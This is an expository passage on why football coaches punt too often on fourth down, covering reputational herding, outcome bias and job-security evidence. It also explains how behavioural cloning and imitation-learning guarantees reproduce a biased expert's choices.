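The same reasoning can make managers timid when a choice tests their ability. On average, new evidence raises a sensible employer's estimate of that ability as much as it lowers it, so a manager who dislikes uncertain pay would rather avoid the test. This would favour punting if employers judged the decision as well as the score, taking a failed attempt as a sign of bad coaching and a punt as no sign at all.

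### Failing in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain why an employer might sensibly judge a decision by what other people decided. In their model, managers who care about their reputations may copy one another and ignore valuable information of their own. The key assumption is that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence and it is sometimes misleading, while less able managers make unrelated mistakes. A shared mistake is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than one a manager makes alone.

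In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) sets out a symmetric version of the model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest in similar projects, which are equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all managers are able, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which ones. Each manager receives a private signal about the projects, which is right 80% of the time for an able manager and 50% of the time for a less able one. Two able managers always receive the same signal. In any other pair, the signals are independent given the projects' quality.

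Suppose the employer believes that both managers followed their signals, and the second was wrong while the first was right. They cannot both be able, because their signals differed. The other possibilities have these probabilities:

- Only the second is able: ¼ × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025
- Only the first is able: ¼ × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.100
- Neither is able: ¼ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The chance that the second manager is able is 0.025 divided by the total of 0.1875, or 13%. The same calculation for the other cases gives the employer's full set of estimates:

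| Second manager's choice | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

Now suppose the first manager declines to invest and the second receives a favourable signal. The two signals cancel out, so the project is as likely to be good as bad. If the second manager invests, the employer's estimate will be 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. If the second manager declines, it will be 65% or 46%, an average of 56%. The second manager therefore copies the first. Once employers realise that the second manager always copies, they learn nothing from it and their estimate stays at 50%, which is still better for the manager than 33%.

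Copying doesn't reduce the investor's expected return here, because the odds are even. But the incentive to copy persists even when the second manager has further private evidence that copying is the wrong choice. If the employer's estimates are still those in the table, dissent benefits that manager only if they are at least 88% sure of being right.

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that a person's reputation fares better after a conventional failure than after an unconventional success, in a line quoted in Mind Matters' *How can someone who fails be faulted when everyone else is failing?* (2024). In the table, a lone success still does slightly better, leaving the estimate at 53% compared with 46% for a shared failure. Keynes's claim holds when able managers are right less than 75% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, a shared failure leaves the estimate at 57%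 and a lone success at only 40%, so agreeing with others is better evidence of ability than being right. We should therefore expect career incentives to favor convention most in fields where even experts often fail.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to make correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only in a special case, which in the symmetric version is when the project is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose everyone starts 60% sure that the project is good, and all signals are independent. The first manager invests, and the second receives an unfavourable signal. The two signals cancel out, so the second manager is still 60% sure that the project is good. The second manager wants employers to think the signal was correct, and a favourable signal is more likely to prove correct, so the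 second manager also invests. A profession that already believes kicking is usually right can therefore herd even if its best members do not make correlated errors.

People also copy for reasons unrelated to their careers. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes investors who decide one after another with their own money. Each sees the earlier choices but not the private signals behind them. Once one choice has been made two more times than the other, every later investor does best to follow the majority, whatever their own signal. With signals that are right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 43% of the time. Even if coaches wanted only to win, they could have come to copy one another's punts in this way.

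Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that it is hard to distinguish herding on a few early signals from herding for reputation using only records of choices and prices. But the two should respond differently to new evidence. A small amount of public information can reverse the first kind, while a manager who copies others for reputation has reason to continue until the evaluators change their minds.

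### Evaluators who judge by the outcome

The employers in these models reason perfectly, but real evaluators also tend to mistake a bad result for a bad decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but carried an 8% risk of death. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died. Of the eight students questioned afterwards, seven agreed that outcomes should not count, but those seven had also shown the bias.

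Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the effect again with 692 participants.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments more closely resembles a fourth-down decision. Forty people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. They knew that a fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble and that the man had no information they lacked.

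| The man's choice | If the gamble wins | If the gamble loses |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Takes the certain $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The gamble's average rating, weighted by the odds, is 4.7, while the certain $200 is rated 10.5, although the gamble pays $40 more on average. Someone who wanted good ratings would take the $200. The bias is the 14-point difference between two ratings of the same gamble. The gap in ratings between the gamble and the $200 does not prove bias on its own, since a sensible person may prefer certain money.

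The raters also considered what the rejected option would have paid. Across all the gambles in the experiment, this affected ratings about half as much as the actual outcome did. After a punt, nobody finds out whether an attempt would have worked, so nobody can judge the coach on that result.

However, outcome bias alone cannot explain why coaches punt. The attempt in Romer's example works 64% of the time, so going for it would improve a coach's reputation on average if evaluators praised success as strongly as they condemned failure. An attempt damages the coach's reputation on average only if blame for failure is more than about 1.8 times as strong as praise for success (0.64/0.36). Blame has to be stronger still to outweigh the better chance of winning that the attempt offers.

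*If I Only Had The Nerve*, an ESPN article by the journalist Michael Lewis, offers a reason for such an imbalance. Coaches depend on other coaches for future work, and a coach who keeps going for it on fourth down implies that the rest have been wrong. Colleagues will call it malpractice if the attempts fail, and will call the coach a maverick or a gambler if they succeed. Fans are a less likely source of the pressure, because they usually shout for the attempt on short fourth downs. The article doesn't test this argument, but it agrees with the herding example, in which a lone success earns less than a shared one.

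Such judgement can affect coaches' decisions only if they anticipate it. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) gives some reason to think that people do. It found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and suggests that people expect their decisions to look worse if they fail. Bill Cowher, then an NFL head coach, made a similar point when ESPN asked him about Romer's advice: "that one time it doesn't work could cost your team a football game".

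### When careers reward dissent

Some models of reputation predict the opposite behaviour. In a 1996 paper, Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole considered managers who differ in how well they interpret new information. An able manager should react strongly to it, so newcomers exaggerate their own opinions to look able. Later in their careers they become too reluctant to change course, because doing so would suggest their earlier judgement was poor. Gilat Levy showed in 2004 that a decision-maker may contradict sound public advice to seem better informed, which economists call anti-herding.

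The predictions differ mainly because of what managers know about themselves. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers have no private information about their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen give each manager a private hint about it. If half of all managers are able, as in the example above, managers no longer all copy once those with a favourable hint have more than a two-thirds chance of being able. Those managers can then dissent to show confidence, and some managers with an unfavourable hint imitate their dissent even when the evidence doesn't support it. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes a similar division among fund managers, in which those with good reputations gather their own information and those with poor ones herd.

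Coaches probably seldom defy convention on fourth down just to impress, since teams almost never went for it when Romer's estimates favoured a kick. A coach's age or experience is still a poor test of career motives, because the models have different implications for newcomers. Newcomers have the most reputation to lose in Holmström's model, which could make them cautious, but they are the boldest in Prendergast and Stole's.

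People who expect dismissal may gamble too. Suppose the employer in the herding example keeps only managers it believes have at least a 50% chance of being able. That chance is 46% after a shared failure and 13% after a lone one, so the manager loses the job after either failure and keeps it after either kind of success. The manager then has no reason to copy and simply tries to be right. If the minimum is 40%, a manager who copies always keeps the job, while one who dissents keeps it only if right. If the minimum is 10%, the manager keeps the job after either failure. The pressure to conform is therefore greatest on someone who would keep the job after a shared failure but lose it after a lone one.

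In finance, a manager about to be fired may take a bet that is bad for investors, because a huge loss is no worse for the manager than a moderate one. This harm largely disappears within a single football game. If only a win can save the coach's job, the play most likely to save it is also the play most likely to win the game. Records from coaches in that position might therefore be better training data than records from coaches with somewhat safer jobs.

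### Why the custom is to kick

Romer points out that herding can magnify a departure from the best choice but cannot explain its direction. If coaches who break with custom lose more from failure than they gain from success, they will keep to any custom, even one of going for it too often. Likewise, in the example with two managers, the second copies the first whether the first invests or not.

The evaluators' existing beliefs could determine which choice career incentives favour. Brandenburger et al. show that managers who care about the current share price may make the choices the stock market already favours, even when they have better information. This can happen however many well-informed firms face a similar decision. Similarly, a coach might kick because owners and fellow coaches think kicking is sound, although this doesn't explain why they think so.

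One possibility is that people generally dislike swings in the chance of winning. Romer cites experiments by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which people chose among gambles that paid out in lottery tickets instead of money. When the gambles, like fourth-down decisions, didn't include a small chance of a very large prize, people were considerably risk-averse, even though their jobs weren't at stake. Part of the blame weight may therefore come from ordinary intuition, which could have established the custom that career incentives now protect.

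### Telling a motive from a miscalculation

A misleading intuition is a calculation error, even if every coach shares it. It can produce the same choices as a career motive, and colleagues may not be able to tell the two apart. Rasmusen (1992) reports a survey about investment proposals within firms, in which 80% of respondents thought revenue forecasts were too high. Of these, 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36% attributed it to inexperience. Unlike such an error, a career motive should change with the decision-maker's circumstances even when the odds, and what the person knows about them, stay the same.

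A new contract makes a coach's job more secure but doesn't make the coach better at calculating the odds, so a coach who goes for it on fourth down more often after signing one was probably protecting the job before. Comparisons between coaches are weaker evidence, because a coach with a secure job may have earned it by making better decisions. Conformity also probably doesn't decline steadily as job security increases, since coaches who are very safe and coaches who are almost certain to be fired both have less reason to conform than those in between.

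Career incentives also depend on other people seeing the decision. Spectators can see a coach choose to punt on fourth down, but few outsiders know which plays the coach rejected on third down. A coach who misjudges risk should make similar mistakes on both downs, while one who fears blame should be more conventional on fourth. The comparison is fair only if the two decisions are about equally difficult and the coach has had similar practice at both.

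Changing the evaluator's norm is the clearest way to distinguish career incentives from mistaken beliefs, because it can reverse the direction of the career bias. An owner might privately tell a coach that punting on fourth and 1 will count against a contract renewal. A career-minded coach would start going for it at once, without any change in beliefs about the odds, while a coach who cared only about winning but had misjudged the odds would continue to punt. Publishing statistics is a less clean test because it may correct the coach's beliefs as well as change the owner's standards.

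A learner trained on ordinary play-by-play records cannot make any of these comparisons, because the records do not include the coach's contract or the owner's expectations.

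## Whether coaches respond to incentives or make mistakes

An analyst can estimate a coach's job prospects separately from the play-by-play records and see whether the coach's choices change with those prospects. Owens and Roach (2018) did this for head coaches in American college football in *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*. Coaches who were more likely to be fired went for it on fourth down less often, and coaches who were more likely to be promoted went for it more often.

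### Job prospects in college football

Owens and Roach used historical data to predict how likely each coach was to be fired or promoted after a season, based only on information available before the season began. Simply comparing coaches who lost their jobs with coaches who kept them could have confused cause and effect, because a school might have fired a coach after several fourth-down attempts failed. They then analysed fourth-down decisions using both predictions and other relevant data. They conclude that coaches with less job security are more likely to make choices that reduce their chance of winning.

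The blame explanation predicts caution from a coach who would survive a conventional failure but not an unconventional one. A coach who is certain to be fired has no such reason for caution, but few coaches can be certain before the season starts. The prospect of promotion can encourage risk instead, because a candidate for a better job may gain a lot by standing out and usually keeps the current job if the attempt fails.

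Team quality might explain the same pattern. Coaches at risk of dismissal tend to have weak teams, which are less likely to gain the yards they need and so have reason to go for it less often. Weak teams are also behind more often, which is a reason to go for it more. An analysis that controls for the score but not for the strength of the offence would remove only the second effect, so these coaches could appear more cautious even if the risk of dismissal didn't affect their decisions.

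A weak offence can justify punting only if it makes the attempt unlikely enough to succeed. In the invented fourth-down example, where success gains twice as much win probability as failure loses, going for it is better whenever the chance of success is above one in three. A coach whose weak team succeeds 40% of the time instead of 50% should still go for it, but should punt if the team succeeds only 30% of the time. Team quality therefore matters mainly in close decisions. On fourth and goal on the 2, Romer found that an attempt needs an 18% chance of success and has about 45%, so hardly any offence is weak enough to justify a field goal early in the game. If insecure coaches also kick more often there, the quality of their teams doesn't explain it.

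Strong teams do not always make more fourth-down attempts, either. In *Here's How Your Coach's Background Affects His Fourth Down Decision-Making*, Stadium noted that Louisiana State and Ohio State, two of the best college offences of 2019, had each made only three by the seventh week. They rarely faced a short fourth down worth attempting, or they were already far ahead. If coaches in line for promotion tend to have teams like these, it is harder to attribute their greater boldness to team quality.

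A coach's understanding of the odds is a harder alternative to rule out, because better decisions could improve a coach's job prospects. Measuring job prospects before the season does not solve this, because coaches keep their habits between seasons. Training also matters. Stadium counted 22 head coaches with a background in offence who had made more attempts that season than any coach with a background in defence. The best comparison would follow the same coach as job prospects change and allow for changes in the team.

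Even with these doubts, the college study is better evidence of a career motive than the overall excess of punts is. If all coaches misjudged the odds in the same way, they would punt too often whatever their job prospects, so a shared mistake cannot explain the difference Owens and Roach found.

### After a failed attempt

Roach and Owens (2024), in *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, used NFL play-by-play data to study how fourth-down results affect coaches' later decisions in the same game. Coaches responded to both successes and failures, but more strongly to failures, and this appears to have made their later decisions worse.

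Some of that imbalance would be reasonable. Suppose a coach expects attempts to succeed 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier attempts, 12 of them successful. One more failure lowers the estimate by 2.9 percentage points, to 12/21 (57.1%), while one more success raises it by only 1.9 points, to 13/21 (61.9%). The failure has a larger effect because failures are more surprising when most attempts work. But a change of three points should affect only close decisions. Coaches who respond to failures by giving up clearly worthwhile attempts are overreacting.

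Roach and Owens suspect that the pattern arises from the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The pattern came mostly from coaches with a background in offence, who may remember the details of a failed play more vividly. Roach and Owens add that these coaches may also be more accountable for such plays, which fits a career motive equally well. A coach might expect more blame for a second failed attempt in one game than for the first, because it could look like stubbornness.

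Longer-lasting reactions are just as ambiguous. Football Perspective's *Coaches Corner* found that teams whose last three attempts in a given situation had failed were about 4.7% less likely to try again than teams whose last three had succeeded. It also describes how Mike Smith, as head coach of the Atlanta Falcons, usually went for it on fourth and short in the opponent's half until some well-known failures in 2011, and almost never afterwards. Smith may have come to believe that such plays rarely work, or he may have learned how much criticism they attract.

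Romer left open whether coaches depart from the choices that maximise points or wins because of their preferences or because they make mistakes. Goff and Locke (2019) tried to answer this question in *Revisiting Romer*, which extended his analysis to the 2002 to 2013 NFL seasons and broadly confirmed the departures. They also estimated the errors in forecasts of points and wins, and the related risk premiums, meaning the average gain that someone gives up for a more predictable result. They found strong signs that risk aversion, rather than poor processing of information, accounts for a substantial part of the departures.

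Their result is evidence against the idea that coaches simply cannot do the calculations. It does not identify their motive, since a coach who dislikes risk and a coach who fears dismissal would both give up points for a safer option. How many points coaches were willing to give up also depends on what they believed. A coach who thinks attempts work 40% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, may appear to be giving up points for safety while trying only to win.

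### Romer's prediction

Romer thought coaches' later behaviour would help to settle the question. If they kicked because of their preferences about risk during a game, their behaviour would not change. If they were trying to win and getting it wrong, they would gradually move towards the choices that win games as they gained experience, better data, faster computers and formal analysis. A career motive would act like a preference in this test, because a coach who knows the odds and fears blame learns nothing useful from more analysis of them. Romer had considered that possibility in *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*, saying that losing through a failed gamble might be worse for a coach than losing by playing safe.

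Formal analysis had been available for decades. In *Operations Research on Football* (1971), Carter and Machol used 8,373 plays from the 1969 season to estimate the point value of a first down at various positions on the field, as Romer later did. Virgil Carter was with the NFL's Cincinnati Bengals, so the work was known within the profession. In *Optimal Strategies on Fourth Down* (1978), Carter and Machol concluded that kicking a field goal with only a short distance to go was a much worse choice than people generally thought.

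Romer's paper had no visible effect at first either. ESPN reported that the average team went for it 15.1 times in 2001, before he circulated the paper, and 14.5 times in 2005. The drop of about 19 attempts across the league is within the normal variation from year to year, so coaches had ignored the advice rather than reacted against it.

The table below combines season totals from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down More Than Ever* (2025) with the league's figures in *2025 NFL offense downs stats by Team*. The league has grown from 28 teams to 32 since 1994 and lengthened its season from 16 games to 17 in 2021, so the rate per team per game is the fairest comparison.

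| Season | Fourth-down attempts | Attempts per team per game | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 1.03 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 0.89 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 0.88 | 46% |
| 2024 | 766 | 1.41 | 57% |
| 2025 | 886 | 1.63 | 55% |

*Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, from the football data company PFF, reports a record average of 30.75 attempts per team in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. The league's table works out to 27.7 for 2025. PFF also credits the Carolina Panthers with 46 attempts where the league lists 40, so the two evidently count differently, but the increase is large by either count.

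Coaches kept going for it on fourth down in the January 2026 playoffs. Newsday (2026) reported 29 attempts on the opening weekend, almost five per game, compared with a little over three in the regular season. In late October 2026, Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions went for it on fourth down from his team's own 24-yard line late in a game. Campbell was already known for such calls, but *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more than Dan Campbell* (Smith, 2026) reported that the Chicago Bears' coach was making them more often. By mid-November, the Lions and the New England Patriots had the season's two most aggressive coaches, according to *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* (Smith, 2026).

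On a simple reading of Romer's test, coaches had been making mistakes and eventually learned better. This interpretation holds only if the odds on fourth down and the consequences for a coach's career both stayed roughly the same.

### Rules, kickers and better plays

The odds did change, because the NFL introduced a new kickoff rule in 2024 and adjusted it in 2025. Teams now start more than five yards further forward after kickoffs than two years earlier, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. On Romer's curve, five yards are worth about 0.3 points. More drives now reach the part of the field where a fourth-down attempt makes sense, so attempts would rise even if no coach had changed their mind.

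The rule may have contributed to the jump from 766 attempts to 886, but it cannot explain changes before 2024. College football, where the NFL's rule does not apply, shows a similar trend. Figures in CBS Sports' *No punt intended* show that college teams went for it on 20.0% of fourth downs in 2016, 24.7% in 2022 and 25.4% in 2024. These are shares of all fourth downs, so an increase in fourth downs would not by itself raise them.

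Changes in kicking should have made fourth-down attempts less common. NFL teams can now prepare the balls used for kicks in advance, which adds a few yards to a kicker's range, and kickers have become more skilled. In 2025, teams tried more field goals from 60 yards or beyond than in all of the 1990s. A coach near the opponent's 40-yard line therefore has a better alternative to going for it than before. Punts fell from 9.32 per game in 2014 to 7.52 in 2024, but field goals replaced some of them, so the number of punts is a poor measure of boldness.

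Coaches may also go for it more often on fourth down because short-yardage plays have improved, which is harder to distinguish from a change in their thinking. One such play is the "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward from behind. On fourth and 1, teams went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and succeeded on 65% of those attempts. In 2024, they went for it 71% of the time and succeeded on 71% of attempts.

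The plays probably improved by more than these six percentage points. Lopez's tracking data showed that coaches prefer to go for it when they need only inches, and that attempts at the long end of "fourth and 1" succeed about 55% of the time. If the additional attempts had succeeded at that rate, the average would have fallen to about 61%, but it rose. This suggests that the typical attempt became about ten percentage points more likely to succeed.

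A coach who only wanted to win had little need of this improvement. Between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, an attempt on fourth and 1 was worth making at any success rate above about 39%, so 65% was already ample. For a coach who fears blame, however, the same improvement could be decisive. With the gain of 6 percentage points and the loss of 4 in Romer's example from that part of the field, the blame weight at which the options tie is

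*w* = 6*p* / 4(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance of success. At 65% the weight is 2.8, and at 71% it is 3.7. A coach with a blame weight of 3 would therefore have punted at the 2014 success rate and gone for it at the 2024 rate, without learning anything about strategy or becoming any less afraid of blame.

This weakens Romer's test, because coaches with fixed preferences may still change their behaviour when the odds improve. But better plays are unlikely to explain the whole change. In the first three quarters, when teams are rarely desperate, teams made nine fourth-down attempts from inside their own 40-yard line in 1994 and 67 in 2024. Success rates and the number of attempts barely changed between 1994 and 2014, although the estimates already favoured going for it far more often than teams did.

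The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of whether coaches are learning. From 2021 to 2025 the Seattle Seahawks made the fewest attempts in the league, but their decisions agreed with PFF's model 79.8% of the time, the second-highest rate. The Bears made 170 attempts and agreed with it only 73.9% of the time. PFF thinks the Bears were too eager. Coaches can be wrong as easily by following a new fashion for boldness as by following the old custom of caution, although some of these disagreements will be decisions too close to call, as Brill and colleagues showed.

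### When the blame moved

Public reaction to fourth-down decisions changed over the same period. In 2009 Patriots coach Bill Belichick went for it on fourth and 2 late in a close game against Indianapolis. The attempt failed and the Patriots lost. The television analyst Tony Dungy said, "You have to play the percentages and punt the ball" (Valley News, 2018).

In October 2018 Jason Garrett, coach of the Dallas Cowboys, was criticised for making the conventional choice. Facing fourth and 1 on the Houston Texans' 42-yard line in overtime, he punted, and the Texans then drove down the field and kicked the winning field goal. PFF estimated that the punt lowered the Cowboys' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. The team's owner, Jerry Jones, said publicly that it had been time to take a risk, and most online commentary condemned the punt. George Chahrouri, PFF's head data scientist,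 told Valley News that the reaction was "flipping" and expected coaches to learn from it quickly.

An owner's public complaint matters more to a coach's job than a journal article does. Owners had also seen aggressive coaching win. The Philadelphia Eagles won the Super Bowl, the league's championship game, at the end of the 2017 season. Their analysts had worked out the odds for various situations in advance and given them to the coach, Doug Pederson, and the owner, Jeffrey Lurie, publicly defended this approach. Valley News argues that Pederson's success showed other coaches what to do and made doing it less risky for their careers.

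Once models were published, anyone could use them to judge coaches. The league's website used one, called the Decision Guide, to grade individual calls. *NFL Week 9's biggest decisions* reported almost no difference in value between going for it and kicking on a failed attempt by Brandon Staley, then coach of the Los Angeles Chargers. The 33rd Team, a football website, has ranked head coaches by the win probability their decisions should have added and by how often they matched a model's advice. It judged each decision by the options available and ignored the result, which avoided the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

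Even fans now make this argument. In *Jets made the 'right' call to go for it despite multiple failed attempts* (2026), The Jet Press defended the New York Jets' decisions on a day when the attempts repeatedly failed. But Maaddi (2024), in *The reward isn't always greater than the risk for aggressive coaches*, noted that people easily second-guess such calls when they don't work, and thought the Eagles' coach had escaped criticism for two failed attempts only because the team held on to win.

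Once these models were published, coaches could see the odds and critics could see which choice to expect of a coach. A coach who had misjudged the odds would go for it more often after seeing the numbers. A coach who already knew the odds but had punted to avoid blame would also go for it more often, because punting was now harder to defend than going for it. The increase in attempts is compatible with both explanations, and Romer's test cannot distinguish between them.

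The timing gives some support to the incentive explanation. Coaches who wanted only to win had decades to use an analysis that a league employee had helped publish. Kevin Kelley, a high-school coach in Arkansas, researched win probability in the mid-2000s and almost entirely stopped punting. Professional teams had far more money for such research and much more to gain from it, but they changed course only after a champion had made aggression respectable. Still, slow learning could produce a similar delay, especially if coaches distrusted academic advice until a rival won with it. Some aggressive coaches also don't rely on models. Missouri's Eli Drinkwitz, one of the more aggressive college coaches early in games, told CBS Sports, "They pay me to make the decisions, not defer to a book."

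The errors coaches still make may be more informative than the ones they have corrected. Roach, who teaches at MTSU, said in an interview published by the university (MTSU, 2020) that coaches remained too conservative even after allowing for distance and score, although this had started to change. Research on NFL coaches' risk tolerance, summarised in BYU's *Risk it or kick it*, also finds that coaches have become bolder but still take fewer risks than win-probability models recommend. Every NFL team can now look up the recommended choice, so ignorance of the odds is no longer a convincing explanation when a coach kicks against clear advice. But the coach may distrust the model or know something it leaves out.

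The most plausible explanation is that both causes contributed. Many coaches probably misjudged the odds, and career incentives gave them little reason to check. The college evidence suggests that those incentives also affected their choices directly.

### Why the date of the data matters

A learner trained on coaches' choices will behave differently depending on when the coaches made them. A policy trained by behavioural cloning would go for it on 42% of fourth-and-1 plays if its data came from 2014, and on 71% if its data came from 2024. If it were trained on equal numbers of plays from both seasons, without dates, it would go for it on about 56%, which may not match the rate of any group of coaches.

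Old and new data can bias a method that infers rewards in opposite directions. In the invented example from earlier, going for it gives a win probability of 0.53 and punting gives 0.50. Under the old standard, the career penalty of 1 for a failed attempt, with λ = 0.1, reduced the value of going for it to 0.48. If critics instead accept a failed attempt that a public model recommended, but penalise a punt against the model's advice by 0.3, then with the same λ, going for it is worth 0.53 to the coach and punting is worth 0.47. The table uses the same Boltzmann-rational choice rule as before, with β = 50, and assumes the learner takes winning to be the coaches' only goal.

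| Source of the data | How often coaches go for it | Advantage of going for it that the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches who want only to win | 82% | +3 percentage points |
| Career-minded coaches, old standard | 27% | −2 points |
| Career-minded coaches, new standard | 95% | +6 points |
| Equal mix of old and new standards | 61% | +0.9 points |

The coaches' career motive is equally strong under both standards, and the true advantage of going for it is 3 points throughout, so only the choice that attracts blame has changed. Recent data would produce a better policy here, because going for it is correct, but the inferred reward would exaggerate its value. A learner that relied on that reward might go for it in other situations where the attempt is not worth making. The mixed data give a more accurate estimate than either source alone, because the two errors partly offset each other,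 but that estimate is still about 2 points too low and would change with the proportions of the mix.

Including the season as an input would at least stop the learner from averaging two customs together. But several things change with the season, including the kickoff rule, kickers' range, the quality of short-yardage plays and the standard that critics apply. The date alone would not show which of these caused a difference between 2005 and 2025. A designer would need to record the rules and the success rates separately, and ideally what the public models recommended at the time.

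Recent choices are also less independent than they appear. If 20 coaches consult similar models and all go for it, their agreement adds little to what the models already implied, and any error in the models becomes a systematic bias in the demonstrations. This could happen in cases like Brill and colleagues' Patriots example, where a public model strongly recommended an attempt that their own analysis found close to a toss-up. A learner that copied coaches who followed such advice would reproduce the model's overconfidence and treat it as expert judgement.

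Newer data do have better coverage. A learner can study 67 early attempts from inside a team's own 40-yard line in the 2024 season, compared with nine in 1994. Older seasons can add examples of rare situations, but short-yardage plays were less effective then, so a designer who pools the seasons without adjustment will underestimate how often an attempt works today.

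## What happens when a policy copies biased choices

A policy trained on coaches' decisions may learn their bias along with their skill, even with plenty of data from one period. The designer may not notice, because the usual test measures only how well the policy predicts what coaches do.

### Scoring a policy by agreement with coaches

Developers usually test a cloned policy on held-out data, which are recorded decisions left out of training. Romer's counts of first-quarter fourth downs show how this test can mislead. Romer trained no policies, so the comparison below is a new calculation from his counts.

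| | Romer's estimates favoured kicking | Romer's estimates favoured going for it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches kicked | 1,595 | 959 | 2,554 |
| Coaches went for it | 9 | 109 | 118 |
| Total | 1,604 | 1,068 | 2,672 |

A policy that always kicks matches the coaches on 2,554 of the 2,672 fourth downs, or 95.6%. A policy that follows Romer's recommendations matches them on 1,704 (1,595 kicks and 109 attempts), or 63.8%. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would therefore choose the policy that always kicks, although by Romer's estimates it makes the worse choice 1,068 times and the other policy never does. The policy that always kicks is also slightly worse than the coaches, who went for it on 109 of those 1,068 downs.

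This ranking doesn't depend on accepting all of Romer's estimates. Suppose Adams is right that teams should punt in their own half, where Romer's estimates favoured 512 attempts and coaches made 7. The best policy would then kick on those 512 fourth downs and match the coaches on 2,202 of the 2,672, or 82.4%. The policy that always kicks would still match them more often, by 13 percentage points.

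Behavioural cloning minimises −log π(a | s), which ranks the policies in the same order as counting matches does. A policy that assigns a 90% probability to Romer's recommendation on every play has an average loss of 0.90, which is worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. A policy that goes for it as often as the coaches did in each of the two columns has a loss of 0.15. Training would push the policy towards the coaches' habits and away from the choices that win more games.

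### What the guarantees cover

Researchers have proved limits on how badly a copied policy can perform, and these guarantees also take the expert as the standard. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound for behavioural cloning. Let H be the number of decisions in the task, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be a policy's expected total cost. If the copy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, then

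J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε

The square appears because errors can compound. At each of H decisions, the copy has a chance ε of departing from the expert. One departure may lead to situations missing from the demonstrations, where the copy may keep making mistakes for up to H further decisions.

Ross and colleagues designed an interactive method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to reduce this problem. The developer trains a policy on the expert's records, lets that policy act, and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. The developer adds the answers to the data, retrains and repeats the process. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

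J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uHε + a constant

Here ε measures the error in situations that the learned policies themselves reach, and *u* is the most that a single departure can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, *u* is small, and the extra cost grows in proportion to H instead of H².

J(expert) appears on the right-hand side of both bounds. A designer who wants the best policy cares about a larger gap, which has two parts:

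J(copy) − J(best) = [J(copy) − J(expert)] + [J(expert) − J(best)]

More demonstrations and more rounds of DAgger can only bring the copy closer to the expert. In the invented fourth-down example, going for it wins 53% of games and punting wins 50%, but career-minded coaches go for it only 27% of the time. A perfect copy of them wins 0.27 × 53% + 0.73 × 50% = 50.8% of games. With DAgger, the coaches would also advise on new situations, but if the same career motive shapes their answers, the copy would still win less than 53%.

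The bounds hold for any cost function because the learner never observes the true costs. They apply whether the function measures the team's losses or the harm to a coach's career, and regardless of which the designer cares about. An accurate copy of the coach wins about as many games as the coach does and would attract about as much blame.

Later work has tightened the guarantees but still measures the copy against the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss described above. They proved that, for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the gap to the expert shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded runs of the task. If the total reward is bounded and one policy applies at every step, the gap does not grow with the number of decisions. Their experiments with a simulated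 walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this prediction. They stress that the expert's policy is arbitrary and "not assumed to be optimal", so the theorem also applies to a timid coach, but it guarantees only that the copy will do nearly as well as that coach.

A learner may also be unable to copy the expert exactly. A self-driving car, for example, may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, attribute the performance gap between expert and learner to three causes: imperfect optimisation, too few demonstrations and this inability to copy. (They call the inability "misspecification", but it is different from a wrong assumption about how people choose.) They also prove a bound on the gap in this case. Both the bound and the three causes concern only the learner's gap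 to the expert, so they don't account for how far the expert falls short of the best policy.

Some imitation methods can do much worse than the flawed expert they copy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) considers methods that represent the values of actions and derive a policy from them. Under a relaxed condition on those values, the learner has to treat every action the expert ever takes as equally good. If the expert takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, the learned policy may take each half the time. The resulting loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task, even if the learner can ask the expert unlimited questions. On Romer's fourth downs, the same equal split would raise the share of worthwhile attempts that teams make from 10% to 50%, but this is an improvement only because the coaches' rarer choice happened to be the better one.

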